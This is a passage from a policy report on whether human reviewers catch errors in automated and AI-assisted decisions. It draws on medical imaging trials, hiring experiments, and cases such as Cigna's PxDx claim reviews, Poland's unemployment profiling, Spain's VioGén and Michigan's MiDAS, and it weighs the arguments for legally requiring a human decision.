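The inexperienced radiologists would have made fewer errors by copying every suggestion, including the planted ones. The most experienced improved on the suggestions by about one percentage point. Sánchez rightly warns against applying these figures to hospitals, because real products make far fewer mistakes and nobody's treatment depended on the ratings. It is also debatable how much of the readers' error was bias, because ten correct suggestions in a row gave them a reason to trust the next one, and choosing between neighbouring categories on the scale is partly a matter of judgment.

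People can also miss a problem because a machine did not flag it. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The sample was tiny and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, the result is a clear example of errors of omission, and a clerk who reads only the agent's summary risks making them too.

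People also follow bad advice when they think it comes from another person. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. The clerk might therefore have much the same problem if a junior colleague replaced her agent.

### Are people and machines better together?

In experiments published in 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested or miss a court date. People predicted better with an algorithm's risk score than without it, but worse than the algorithm did alone, and they were poor at judging when the algorithm was wrong. The score also influenced their predictions differently for Black and white defendants.

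A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Such losses were most typical of tasks that required a decision, which are the tasks that mandates for a human decision cover.

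The knee study is an exception to this pattern. The AI was more accurate than the average clinician, yet clinicians and the AI together were more accurate than either alone. One possible reason is that the clinicians could check the AI's diagnosis in seconds by looking at the scan. Sánchez hypothesizes that people benefit more from AI when they can check its output easily than when checking takes nearly as much reasoning as doing the task from scratch.

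This fits a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors could consult the model as they liked and did not have to review a finished recommendation, so the trial did not test a mandate directly. But it shows that qualified people can fail to use better answers that are available to them. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, which lowers e and makes it harder for a reviewer to improve on their answers.

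Later results are less negative but still inconclusive. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from September 2026, notes that a second GPT-4 trial found a modest improvement when doctors received information about the patient in stages. It also reports a sign of overreliance in its own simulated consultations, where the AI made suggestions while the doctor was talking to the patient. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and found that AI tools sometimes improved clinicians' decisions and sometimes did not, often for unclear reasons.

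### Following the machine when it fits a prejudice

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, mainly to study selective agreement with advice. Participants judged cases with advice from an algorithm or a human expert, and showed no general tendency to defer to the algorithm. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow negative advice about someone from an ethnic minority, but this effect did not reappear among civil servants. By the time of that experiment, officials knew the dangers of such advice from a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefits fraud.

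In 2023, the European Commission's research centre ran a larger test with 1,411 professionals who worked in hiring or banking in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the test. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned money based on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

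The researchers randomly assigned 460 professionals to work without AI, 474 to work with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 to work with a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. They warned the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate. The warning had no visible effect, since this group gave the generic AI's grades as much weight as the second group gave the fair AI's.

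Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. Human oversight therefore failed to stop the discrimination that the AI introduced, even though preventing such harm is one of the stated purposes of Article 14 of the AI Act.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion (a reluctance to follow an algorithm even when it would help) rather than automation bias. The evidence for reluctance is strong. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, and participants with access to the AI earned no more than those without it.

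The evidence for selective agreement is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Participants favoured the kinds of applicants they had said they preferred, and they overrode the fair AI partly for that reason. But their preferences influenced their choices about equally whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI, so the AI does not seem to have given them an excuse to discriminate more. The generic AI also pushed their choices towards its own recommendations.

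### Evidence that AI support works

The best evidence of benefit comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial with real patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI marked suspicious areas and sorted the scans so that some went to one radiologist and others to two.

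Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for those without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were slightly less common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), though this difference could be due to chance. The radiologists' reading workload fell by about 44%, according to Sánchez.

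This is much stronger evidence than an experiment with 27 or even 40 readers, and it shows that automation bias need not cancel out the advantages of AI. The Swedish trial is good evidence for giving radiologists AI. It provides much less evidence about whether requiring a human decision improves on the machine's own, because it compared people assisted by a machine with people working without one. Testing that would require a third group of women whose scans only the AI read, and the trial had no such group.

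*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) argues that doctors trusting AI too little does more harm than doctors trusting it too much. This is plausible for accurate systems, because reviewers see far more correct outputs than wrong ones and so have many more chances to replace a correct output with a wrong one. If the benefits agent's error rate fell from 5% to 2%, the clerk in the earlier example would miss 24 of its errors in 2,000 files but introduce about 59 of her own. Telling her to be more sceptical would help only if she became more sceptical of the files the agent got wrong.

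### Testing the remedies

One remedy is to make reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. These designs reduced overreliance more than adding explanations did, but participants rated the most effective designs lowest. Many more people recommend such measures than test them. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, an October 2026 survey of other reviews, found that those reviews mostly proposed remedies without evaluating how well they worked.

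Judging a case before seeing the machine's recommendation takes longer. In the knee study, reading a scan took an average of 14.0 seconds without AI and 9.4 seconds with it, so reading unaided first would have cancelled out the time saved. The clerk would have to spend ten minutes reading each file before she could use the agent's work. But her first answers would give the office a record of where she and the agent disagreed and whether she then changed her answer, which would help it estimate c and f.

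Explanations are a more popular remedy, partly because they require less effort from the reviewer, but the results are disappointing. The Radiological Society of North America reports on a study that compared two ways for an AI to explain a diagnosis to doctors. A local explanation highlights part of the image, while a global one shows similar images from earlier cases. When the AI was right, doctors were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were right only 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones.

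Local explanations made doctors more accurate when the AI was right but had little effect on how often they caught its errors. If that AI had been wrong in 10% of cases, doctors with local explanations would have been wrong in about 14% and doctors with global ones in about 21%, so both groups would have done worse than the AI alone. Dr Yi, one of the researchers, said that doctors tended to trust the AI more quickly with local explanations, whether or not it was right.

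Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians when an AI is systematically wrong. Clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states read nine descriptions of patients, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The biased predictions made them less accurate, and a doctor outside the study observed in MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* that explanations did not significantly reduce the harm. This is a problem for rules that rely on showing the reviewer the basis for a recommendation, such as the FDA's test for decision-support software.

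Training has not solved the problem either. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six written cases. One group received AI advice with serious errors planted in three of the cases, and reasoned less accurately than the group that received unaltered advice. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show how much the training helped, if at all.

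A specific warning may do more than a general course. In *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, a 2023 experiment on selecting job applicants, telling participants about possible system errors led them to check the information more thoroughly, but reminding them of their responsibility for the decision did not. Participants who checked more also tended to choose better applicants.

That result casts some doubt on accountability as a remedy, at least when it is only a sentence in the instructions. But Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people doing a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors if they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. It probably matters what reviewers have to answer for, since a clerk whose manager asks only about the backlog has a reason not to open the file.

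One remedy proposed in the knee study was to hide the AI's diagnosis whenever it was more likely to mislead a clinician than to correct one. This would reduce automation bias by an estimated 41.7%, a figure calculated from existing readings rather than a new trial. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation study from January 2026, found that hiding poor predictions helped when the human was more accurate than the machine, but showing every prediction was better when the machine was more accurate. An office would therefore need to know whether its reviewers or the machine were more accurate before deciding whether to hide predictions.

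### From the laboratory to an official with a quota

Most of this evidence comes from doctors looking at images. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review from October 2026, points out that the controlled experiments on automation bias in imaging cover mammograms, chest X-rays and pathology, and that nobody has run a comparable one on live ultrasound. It is therefore uncertain whether the results apply to other kinds of scan, and much more uncertain whether they apply to decisions about housing benefit.

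An experiment also removes most of the pressures of an office. Participants usually work for an hour or two, know that researchers are watching and lose nothing by disagreeing with the machine. An official who handles 400 files every day may have to justify each reversal in writing and explain a growing backlog. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites evidence that automation bias is worse under time pressure, in ambiguous or rare cases, and on screens that make acceptance the default. All three conditions are common in offices, so officials may well catch fewer errors than participants in experiments.

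In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the hiring and banking professionals, Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Participants also wanted to know when they should override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the centre's summary of the study, recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases.

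Short experiments cannot show what happens to reviewers over months or years. Faas and colleagues note that watching an AI for long periods can become monotonous and detach people from the work they trained for. Their skills may fade too. Sánchez discusses a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who looked for precancerous growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The study had no control group, and the mix of patients may have changed. But if the decline is real, reviewers who can catch a machine's mistakes at first may gradually lose that ability by working with it.

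Laboratory experiments may also understate how well officials review recommendations. Researchers often plant far more errors than a working system would make, and participants cannot consult a colleague or telephone the applicant. A clerk with ten years' experience of housing claims may recognise an implausible refusal immediately. The Dutch civil servants did not share the other participants' bias, which suggests that experience and a recent scandal can change how people treat a machine's advice.

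Researchers can count errors in diagnosing a torn knee ligament because surgery or a panel of specialists can establish whether it has torn. Many official decisions have no such test, which is the main obstacle to applying the same method to them. Whether a parent made "reasonable efforts" to find work depends partly on how the words are interpreted, and two careful officials may disagree. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises the same difficulty with fairness in hiring, where the developer and the employer may define a fair outcome differently. If nobody can say what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, it is hard to prove that the machine swayed the actual reviewer. The paper concludes that, for now, expert testimony seems to be the only workable way to prove automation bias.

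## What records from working systems show about rubber-stamping

An office can seldom test its reviewers against known right answers, but its software records much of what they do, which can help show whether they are rubber-stamping. Investigators cannot directly observe whether a reviewer who approved a recommendation might have decided differently. They have to infer it from how long reviewers spent on each case, how often they changed the machine's recommendation, how often appeals reversed their decisions, and what reasons they wrote down.

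### 1.2 seconds a claim

A very short time can settle the question by itself, which none of the other records can do.

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, uses a system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") to compare claims with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepts for each illness. If a claim doesn't match, the system marks it for refusal and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to make such decisions. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained internal documents showing that these doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

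That comes to about 100 hours of work, whereas spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, or roughly 3,000 every working day. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off on 50 claims took ten seconds: "We literally click and submit."

Cigna called it "incorrect" that its doctors reject claims without examining them, and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. It added that the review takes place after treatment, so no patient goes without care. A better defence might be that Cigna made the medical judgment when it listed the illnesses that justify a test. Comparing a claim with that list would then take no more thought than comparing an income with a limit.

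This defence depends on the list being right for the patient. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had bone pain and took a $350 blood test, which confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid. The case shows that review by a second doctor doesn't guarantee a correct decision, at least when that doctor works for the same insurer, though one case can't establish how often the list was wrong.

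Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued it had kept this promise because its doctors used the system. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected that argument. The judge found that a plan with this wording does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm. The patients therefore also had a plausible claim under the California rule that reserves refusals for clinicians, which predates SB 1120. The US Tax Court accepted a bare signature on a tax penalty, but that statute required only a supervisor's approval, whereas Cigna's plans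 promised a doctor's determination.

The judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, and nobody has proved them yet. Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". Cigna also produced evidence, which the patients could not rebut, that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through the system. In their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed in August, the two sides proposed that arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action end in March 2027. The court's schedule puts the trial in November 2027.

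### Clerks who hardly ever changed a profile

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk interviewed each person and chose from preset answers on a screen. The software gave each answer up to eight points, added up the points and recommended a profile, but the clerk made the final choice. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that 33% of unemployed people ended up in the third profile, which gave access to very little.

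The clerks almost always accepted the recommendation. An early count found that they changed fewer than 1% of profiles, and later research put the figure below 4%. Yet 44% of job-centre staff called the software useless in their everyday work, according to an official evaluation cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), so a high opinion of it does not seem to explain why they agreed. Some may have meant only that they learned nothing new from it. But if staff found it useless and still followed it more than 96% of the time, they were probably not checking its recommendations very carefully.

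It is also unlikely that the clerks agreed because the profiles were right. The law required help to suit each person's needs, but the ministry had adjusted the formula to sort the unemployed into three groups of fixed proportions, at first 20%, 60% and 20%. It did no statistical analysis of people's needs or their chances of finding work. The profiles were therefore partly a way to ration money, and a clerk who studied each person's situation carefully should have disagreed with them fairly often.

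The override rate misses one kind of human influence, however. Some clerks chose answers that would produce the profile they wanted, or the one the unemployed person wanted. These cases were recorded as agreement with the system, even though the clerk had chosen the result. A single national percentage also doesn't show how differently clerks used the system. Niklas found that many treated the computer's result as final, while others treated it as one part of a broader assessment.

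Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, specified which personal data the system used. The clerks' passivity was not a reason for the ruling. The government dropped the system the following year.

### A police score that officers can raise

A low override rate is harder to interpret when the machine makes a real prediction. Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to assess women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, the software estimates the risk of another attack, and the woman's protection depends on that estimate. Officers can raise the risk level if they think it is too low.

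Spanish police accept the VioGén risk score about 95% of the time, according to officials quoted in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), which reprints a New York Times investigation. Eticas' external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the same figure and concludes that the decision is in effect left to an algorithm. The figure is less reliable than its repetition suggests. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces it to a 2014 study, and The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) cautions that the audit relied on limited data.

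Even if the 95% figure is right, it does not establish that officers rubber-stamp the ratings. About 14% of women whom the software rated at low risk later reported further harm, as did 8% of those it rated at negligible risk. An officer who accepted 100 "low" ratings would expect about 14 of the women to report further harm, even if every rating was the best estimate possible at the time. The ministry has to decide whether a 14% risk should count as low, because an officer cannot settle that by reading one file more carefully.

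In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the victims had a negligible or low score. This too is weaker evidence than it looks, because most women assessed in VioGén receive one of those two ratings, and many of the victims would have had them even if the software worked fairly well. A woman with a high score also gets more protection, which may prevent the attack that the software predicted.

To find out whether officers add anything, researchers would need to compare women whose scores an officer raised with similar women whose scores were left unchanged. Nobody seems to have done this. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, says in the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* that there are no good answers on how the police use the tool. Eticas offered the ministry a free, confidential internal audit, but the ministry never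 accepted, so Eticas worked from outside (Eticas, 2024).

### What appeals can and cannot measure

Reversals on appeal come closer to measuring mistakes, because somebody has looked at the case again. But they cover only the people who appeal.

If a is the share of refusals that people appeal and r is the share of those appeals that succeed, and if the appeal body is always right, the share of all refusals that were wrong lies between

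ar and ar + (1 − a).

In 2023, a congressional committee noted that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded, ProPublica reported. Out of 1,000 refusals, that means about 200 appeals and 160 reversals. The share of refusals that were wrong was therefore between 16%, if every refusal without an appeal was correct, and 96%, if every such refusal was wrong. The true figure is probably well below 96%, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed because the patient sends in new records.

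Even the bottom of the range is bad, and shows that a fresh review can change many outcomes. These were requests for approval before treatment, though, not PxDx claims. For PxDx, Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Across the insurers covered by federal data, customers appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million refusals in 2021, according to PBS News Hour. At that rate, the formula gives a range from almost nothing to almost everything, so a small number of reversals is very weak evidence that an insurer's refusals were correct.

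### Reasons only for disagreement

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend next steps to officials in immigration cases, including those of people facing removal from the country. Privacy International obtained documents about the tool through freedom of information requests, and the press reported on them in November 2024. Officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but could accept one by clicking a button, without explanation. The Home Office responded that the tool follows fixed rules to organise work and that an official reviews every recommendation.

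This design is defensible because officials can override a tool out of prejudice, as some of the hiring and banking professionals in the European Commission's experiment did, and having to write a reason may stop them. Similarly, clerks in Polish job centres had to justify a profile only if it differed from the recommended one.

But the rule makes agreeing quicker than disagreeing, and it leaves no record of whether officials considered the recommendations they accepted. If an official accepts 500 recommendations and rejects five, an auditor will find explanations for the five rejections but only clicks for the 500 acceptances, and those clicks look the same whether the official read all 500 files or none. The documents about IPIC therefore show that officials had a strong temptation to rubber-stamp, but not how many did so.

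### Checked and unchecked accusations in Michigan

Michigan's records are unusual because they allow a comparison between decisions made with and without human involvement. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. When the system found a discrepancy, such as a difference between what a worker and an employer had reported, it sent the worker an online questionnaire. If the worker did not reply in time, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud by itself. Many workers never saw the questionnaire because it went to an online account they no longer used. Those found guilty had to repay the disputed sum, plus a penalty of four times that amount.

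The state later reviewed these findings. Of 40,195 that the system had made alone, 85% were wrong. Of another 22,589 in which a person had played some part, 44% were wrong. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

These figures don't measure how good the reviewers were, because they count only the accusations that the agency actually made. They leave out cases in which a member of staff reviewed the evidence and cleared the worker. People usually cite the figures to show either that human review halved the error rate or that human reviewers still got nearly half of their cases wrong, and both statements are arithmetically correct.

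The published numbers are consistent with staff catching most of the mistakes or none of them. Suppose the suspicions that reached staff were unfounded as often as the others, or 85 times in 100. If staff upheld all 15 sound ones and 44% of their findings were still wrong, they upheld about 12 unfounded ones and rejected the other 73, which means they caught 86% of the mistakes. But staff may have mostly handled workers who had answered the questionnaire, and only 44% of those suspicions were unfounded to begin with. In that case, staff may not have caught any mistakes.

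Roughly 9,900 people received a false finding of fraud after someone at the agency had handled their case, so a person's involvement did not make an accusation reliable.

### Workers who noticed that the score was wrong

The best evidence of successful review comes from the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since 2016, hotline staff have seen a score from 1 to 20 estimating the risk that a child will later need to be removed from home. They then recommend whether to investigate the family. The county investigates the highest-scoring cases by default, and a supervisor has to approve any decision not to.

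For a time, a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a 2020 paper by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, compared the scores staff had seen with correctly recalculated ones. Staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, and presumably noticed when the score did not fit.

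This is close to an ideal test of rubber-stamping because it compares how the same people responded to right and wrong recommendations during their ordinary work. They responded differently to the two, but that does not show that they caught every error.

Other child welfare workers also seem to use scores selectively. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examined word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. They were not deferring blindly, and their approach may be sensible because a mid-range score gives little guidance on what to do, but they may also have ignored useful information. Transcripts have an advantage over logs here because they show what people discussed, not only what they clicked.

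One Spanish judge told the BBC that she exercises similar independence. She treats VioGén as one element among several, and she sometimes grants a restraining order to a woman it rates as low risk and sometimes finds no danger where it reports a medium or high risk. This is her own account, though, and the clinicians in the knee study also denied that the AI had misled them.

### The working conditions behind failed review

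Journalists and courts look into a system when something has gone wrong, so these cases leave out offices where clerks read every file, and they cannot show how common rubber-stamping is. They are more useful for comparing the conditions people worked in, although so few cases can only suggest what causes rubber-stamping.

In the clearest failure, Cigna saved money only if nobody did the review properly. Its officials estimated in 2014 that adding a nerve test to the PxDx list would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, which a nurse and then a doctor examine, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. At $200 each, reviewing all 17,800 that way would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the refusals saved. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases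 each had cleared, so a doctor who started opening files would have fallen behind immediately.

Reviewers in the failed systems often lacked the information or knowledge to disagree. Cigna's doctors did not see patient records, and two said the claims lacked basic details such as the patient's gender. Few Spanish police officers have training in violence against women, according to AlgorithmWatch, and some follow the software blindly. Allegheny's hotline staff, by contrast, had their own evidence about each family and were used to judging it.

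The people affected often lacked the information to point out mistakes, and reviewers who never hear about their mistakes have little reason to change how they work. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that Polish officials advised clerks to hide the questionnaire and its preset answers from the unemployed people they interviewed, because the officials feared that people would game it. People who never saw their answers could not correct them. In the Eticas audit, only 35% of women knew their VioGén score.

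Extra work for disagreeing is a less reliable sign of rubber-stamping. Reviewers in Poland and at the Home Office faced it, but so did staff in Allegheny, who still resisted wrong scores even though they needed a supervisor's consent. The extra work probably does the most harm when reviewers are short of time or have no independent grounds for objecting.

*How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish job centres, found that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology all affect how well front-line staff can oversee a system. It argues that earlier research focused too much on people's cognitive limits.

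## Responsibility and the case for requiring a human decision

Since reviewers often miss a machine's mistakes, the case for a mandate cannot rest only on the fact that people are able to notice them. The usual argument has three premises:

- Some decisions call for error correction, for consideration by a person, or for someone who can answer for the result.
- A human reviewer can supply these things.
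- A legal duty will make reviewers supply them.

Critics attack different premises. The law professor Aziz Huq doubts that people have a general claim to a human decision. Ben Green, one of the researchers who tested how people use risk scores, mostly doubts that reviewers can do what the law requires of them.

### Whether a decision needs a person

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq considers four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for the state to treat people as individuals, and harm to third parties. He concludes that none of them justifies a general right. Human officials generalise too, and their real reasons can be as hard to discover as those behind a model's output. A clerk who distrusts applicants with gaps in their work history applies a crude statistical rule, perhaps without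 knowing it. Huq instead proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would oblige the state to build and test its tools properly.

This objection is serious, but it leaves out the people whom an accurate agent still wrongs. Suppose an agent refuses 50,000 applications and is right about 98% of them. It probably decides better than most offices, yet it has wrongly refused 1,000 people, and a right to a well-calibrated tool gives them no grounds for complaint. Huq could reply that human officials would have wronged more people, and that may well be true, but each of the 1,000 still has a reason to want a person to look at their case.

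Defenders of human decisions tend to argue from how the decision is made. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that in a democracy, those who judge others should themselves be open to judgment, and a machine is not. The philosopher John Tasioulas has since argued that debates about replacing judges focus too much on outcomes and neglect whether the decision-maker can explain and answer for the decision, though he does not conclude that machines may never replace judges. Both arguments seem strong for decisions about prison sentences but rather weak for decisions about phone contracts.

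*AllotNet* (2026), a proposal for allocating humanitarian aid, bases the need for a human decision on the harm a mistake could do. Aid agencies can automate quickly if a mistake would mean a wasted trip, but if it could deprive someone of aid, a human whom people can ask for an explanation must make the final decision. The machine ranks people and builds a queue for review, but it may not reject anyone. A person sets the weights behind the ranking and can veto the result. However, a low place in the queue can amount to a rejection. If the aid runs out after 600 families, the family in 900th place gets nothing.

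### What a reviewer can supply

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies require. Experiments since then support a weaker conclusion, because some reviewers, such as the clinicians who read knee scans, do correct more errors than they introduce. But a legislator who requires a reviewer without testing the arrangement doesn't know whether that reviewer will do the same.

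In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price challenge the assumption that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both, since it can as easily combine their weaknesses. They also distinguish nine roles a person in the loop might play, including correcting errors, protecting dignity, taking responsibility and slowing the process down. They want lawmakers to specify which role they intend, because an arrangement that suits one role can be bad for another. For example, an office that wants errors corrected might hide the agent's recommendation until the clerk has formed her own view, while one that mainly wants applicants to feel heard might have her telephone them.

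Slowing the process down may be the most underrated of these roles. Suppose a faulty update makes the benefits agent count savings as income, so that it wrongly refuses 8,000 people. Without a clerk, all 8,000 letters could go out overnight. If a clerk has to approve each letter and gets through 400 a day, only 2,000 will have gone out after five working days. If angry phone calls have revealed the fault by then, the office can stop the other 6,000, even if the clerk has not read any of the files.

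However, the office could get the same delay by limiting the system to 400 letters a day, which would cost much less than a clerk. So this argument supports speed limits at least as well as it supports mandates. A clerk is better than a speed limit only if she might notice something, for instance that refusals have tripled since Monday.

A reviewer can reduce errors on average, but she has to give consideration to each person individually. A clerk who reads half the files carefully might halve the errors, but she has given no consideration to the people in the other half.

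A person is answerable when others can properly ask for their reasons and they are in a position to give them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) bases its account of responsibility for agents on this idea. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that real human control requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, and its results to trace back to somebody who understands the system and can change it. Its example of failure is the use of Aadhaar, India's national biometric database, to check customers' identity at ration shops. When the system denied someone food, it did not respond to the constitutional commitment to feed people, and no identifiable person was effectively responsible.

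Defenders of mandates can fairly argue that even a hurried reviewer gives people someone to contact. A clerk may not know why the agent recommended refusing an application, but she can take the applicant's call, open the file and find the missing medical certificate. This helps the applicant only if she has the power to reverse the decision.

Agents make human review harder because a reviewer may have to judge many decisions instead of one recommendation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that reviewing each decision becomes impractical when agents make hundreds in succession across a network, though their human supervisors may still be liable if something goes wrong.

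### Whether a legal duty changes what reviewers do

Without a legal duty to have a person decide, a company under pressure to cut costs has a reason to remove its reviewers. The duty also gives courts something to enforce, as three of the Uber drivers found when the company could not show that anyone had really considered their cases. A clerk who asks for more time per file is also in a stronger position if she can tell her manager that the law requires a proper review.

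A law can more easily put a person in the process than make that person pay attention. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a report by 404 Media that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI had lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. McClune also argues that organisations penalise people who override the system. This is an opinion article, but the monthly scorecards that Cigna sent its doctors are a good example of this problem.

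The law itself can encourage sham reviews. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, which it withdrew in 2025, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. Wilson and colleagues point out that this gave companies a reason to describe a system as having a "human in the loop" without being more specific.

Green's more worrying objection is that mandates can do harm even when everyone follows them. In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, Green writes that mandates create a loophole for agencies to "adopt flawed algorithms" and "shirk accountability" for the resulting harm. A promise that a person will check every case can reassure a legislature that would otherwise have rejected the software.

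Whether this objection succeeds depends on what would have happened without the mandate. Suppose a fraud detector wrongly accuses 1,000 people a year and reviewers clear 300 of them. The mandate spared those 300 people if the agency would have bought the software anyway, but it helped harm the other 700 if the promise of human review persuaded the legislature to allow the software. Both situations probably occur, and it is hard to know which is more common.

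### Blame for a harm the reviewer could not prevent

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a complex automated system fails. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the person takes the damage, which protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly flying the plane themselves, stalled it. By the standards of its certification, the autopilot had not malfunctioned. This left the human pilot as "the only possible malfunction", Elish observes in a passage quoted in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026).

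A person in a crumple zone can deserve some of the blame, and the injustice is that the blame stops with them. In a later case, from 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a television show on a phone, and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The driver was at fault, since the job was to watch the road. But Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking, and accident investigators criticised the company for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to automation.

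Melanie Fink, a legal scholar who has written about human oversight under the AI Act, uses the term "liability sponge" for a similar problem, in which a reviewer bears legal responsibility for a harm they could not have prevented.

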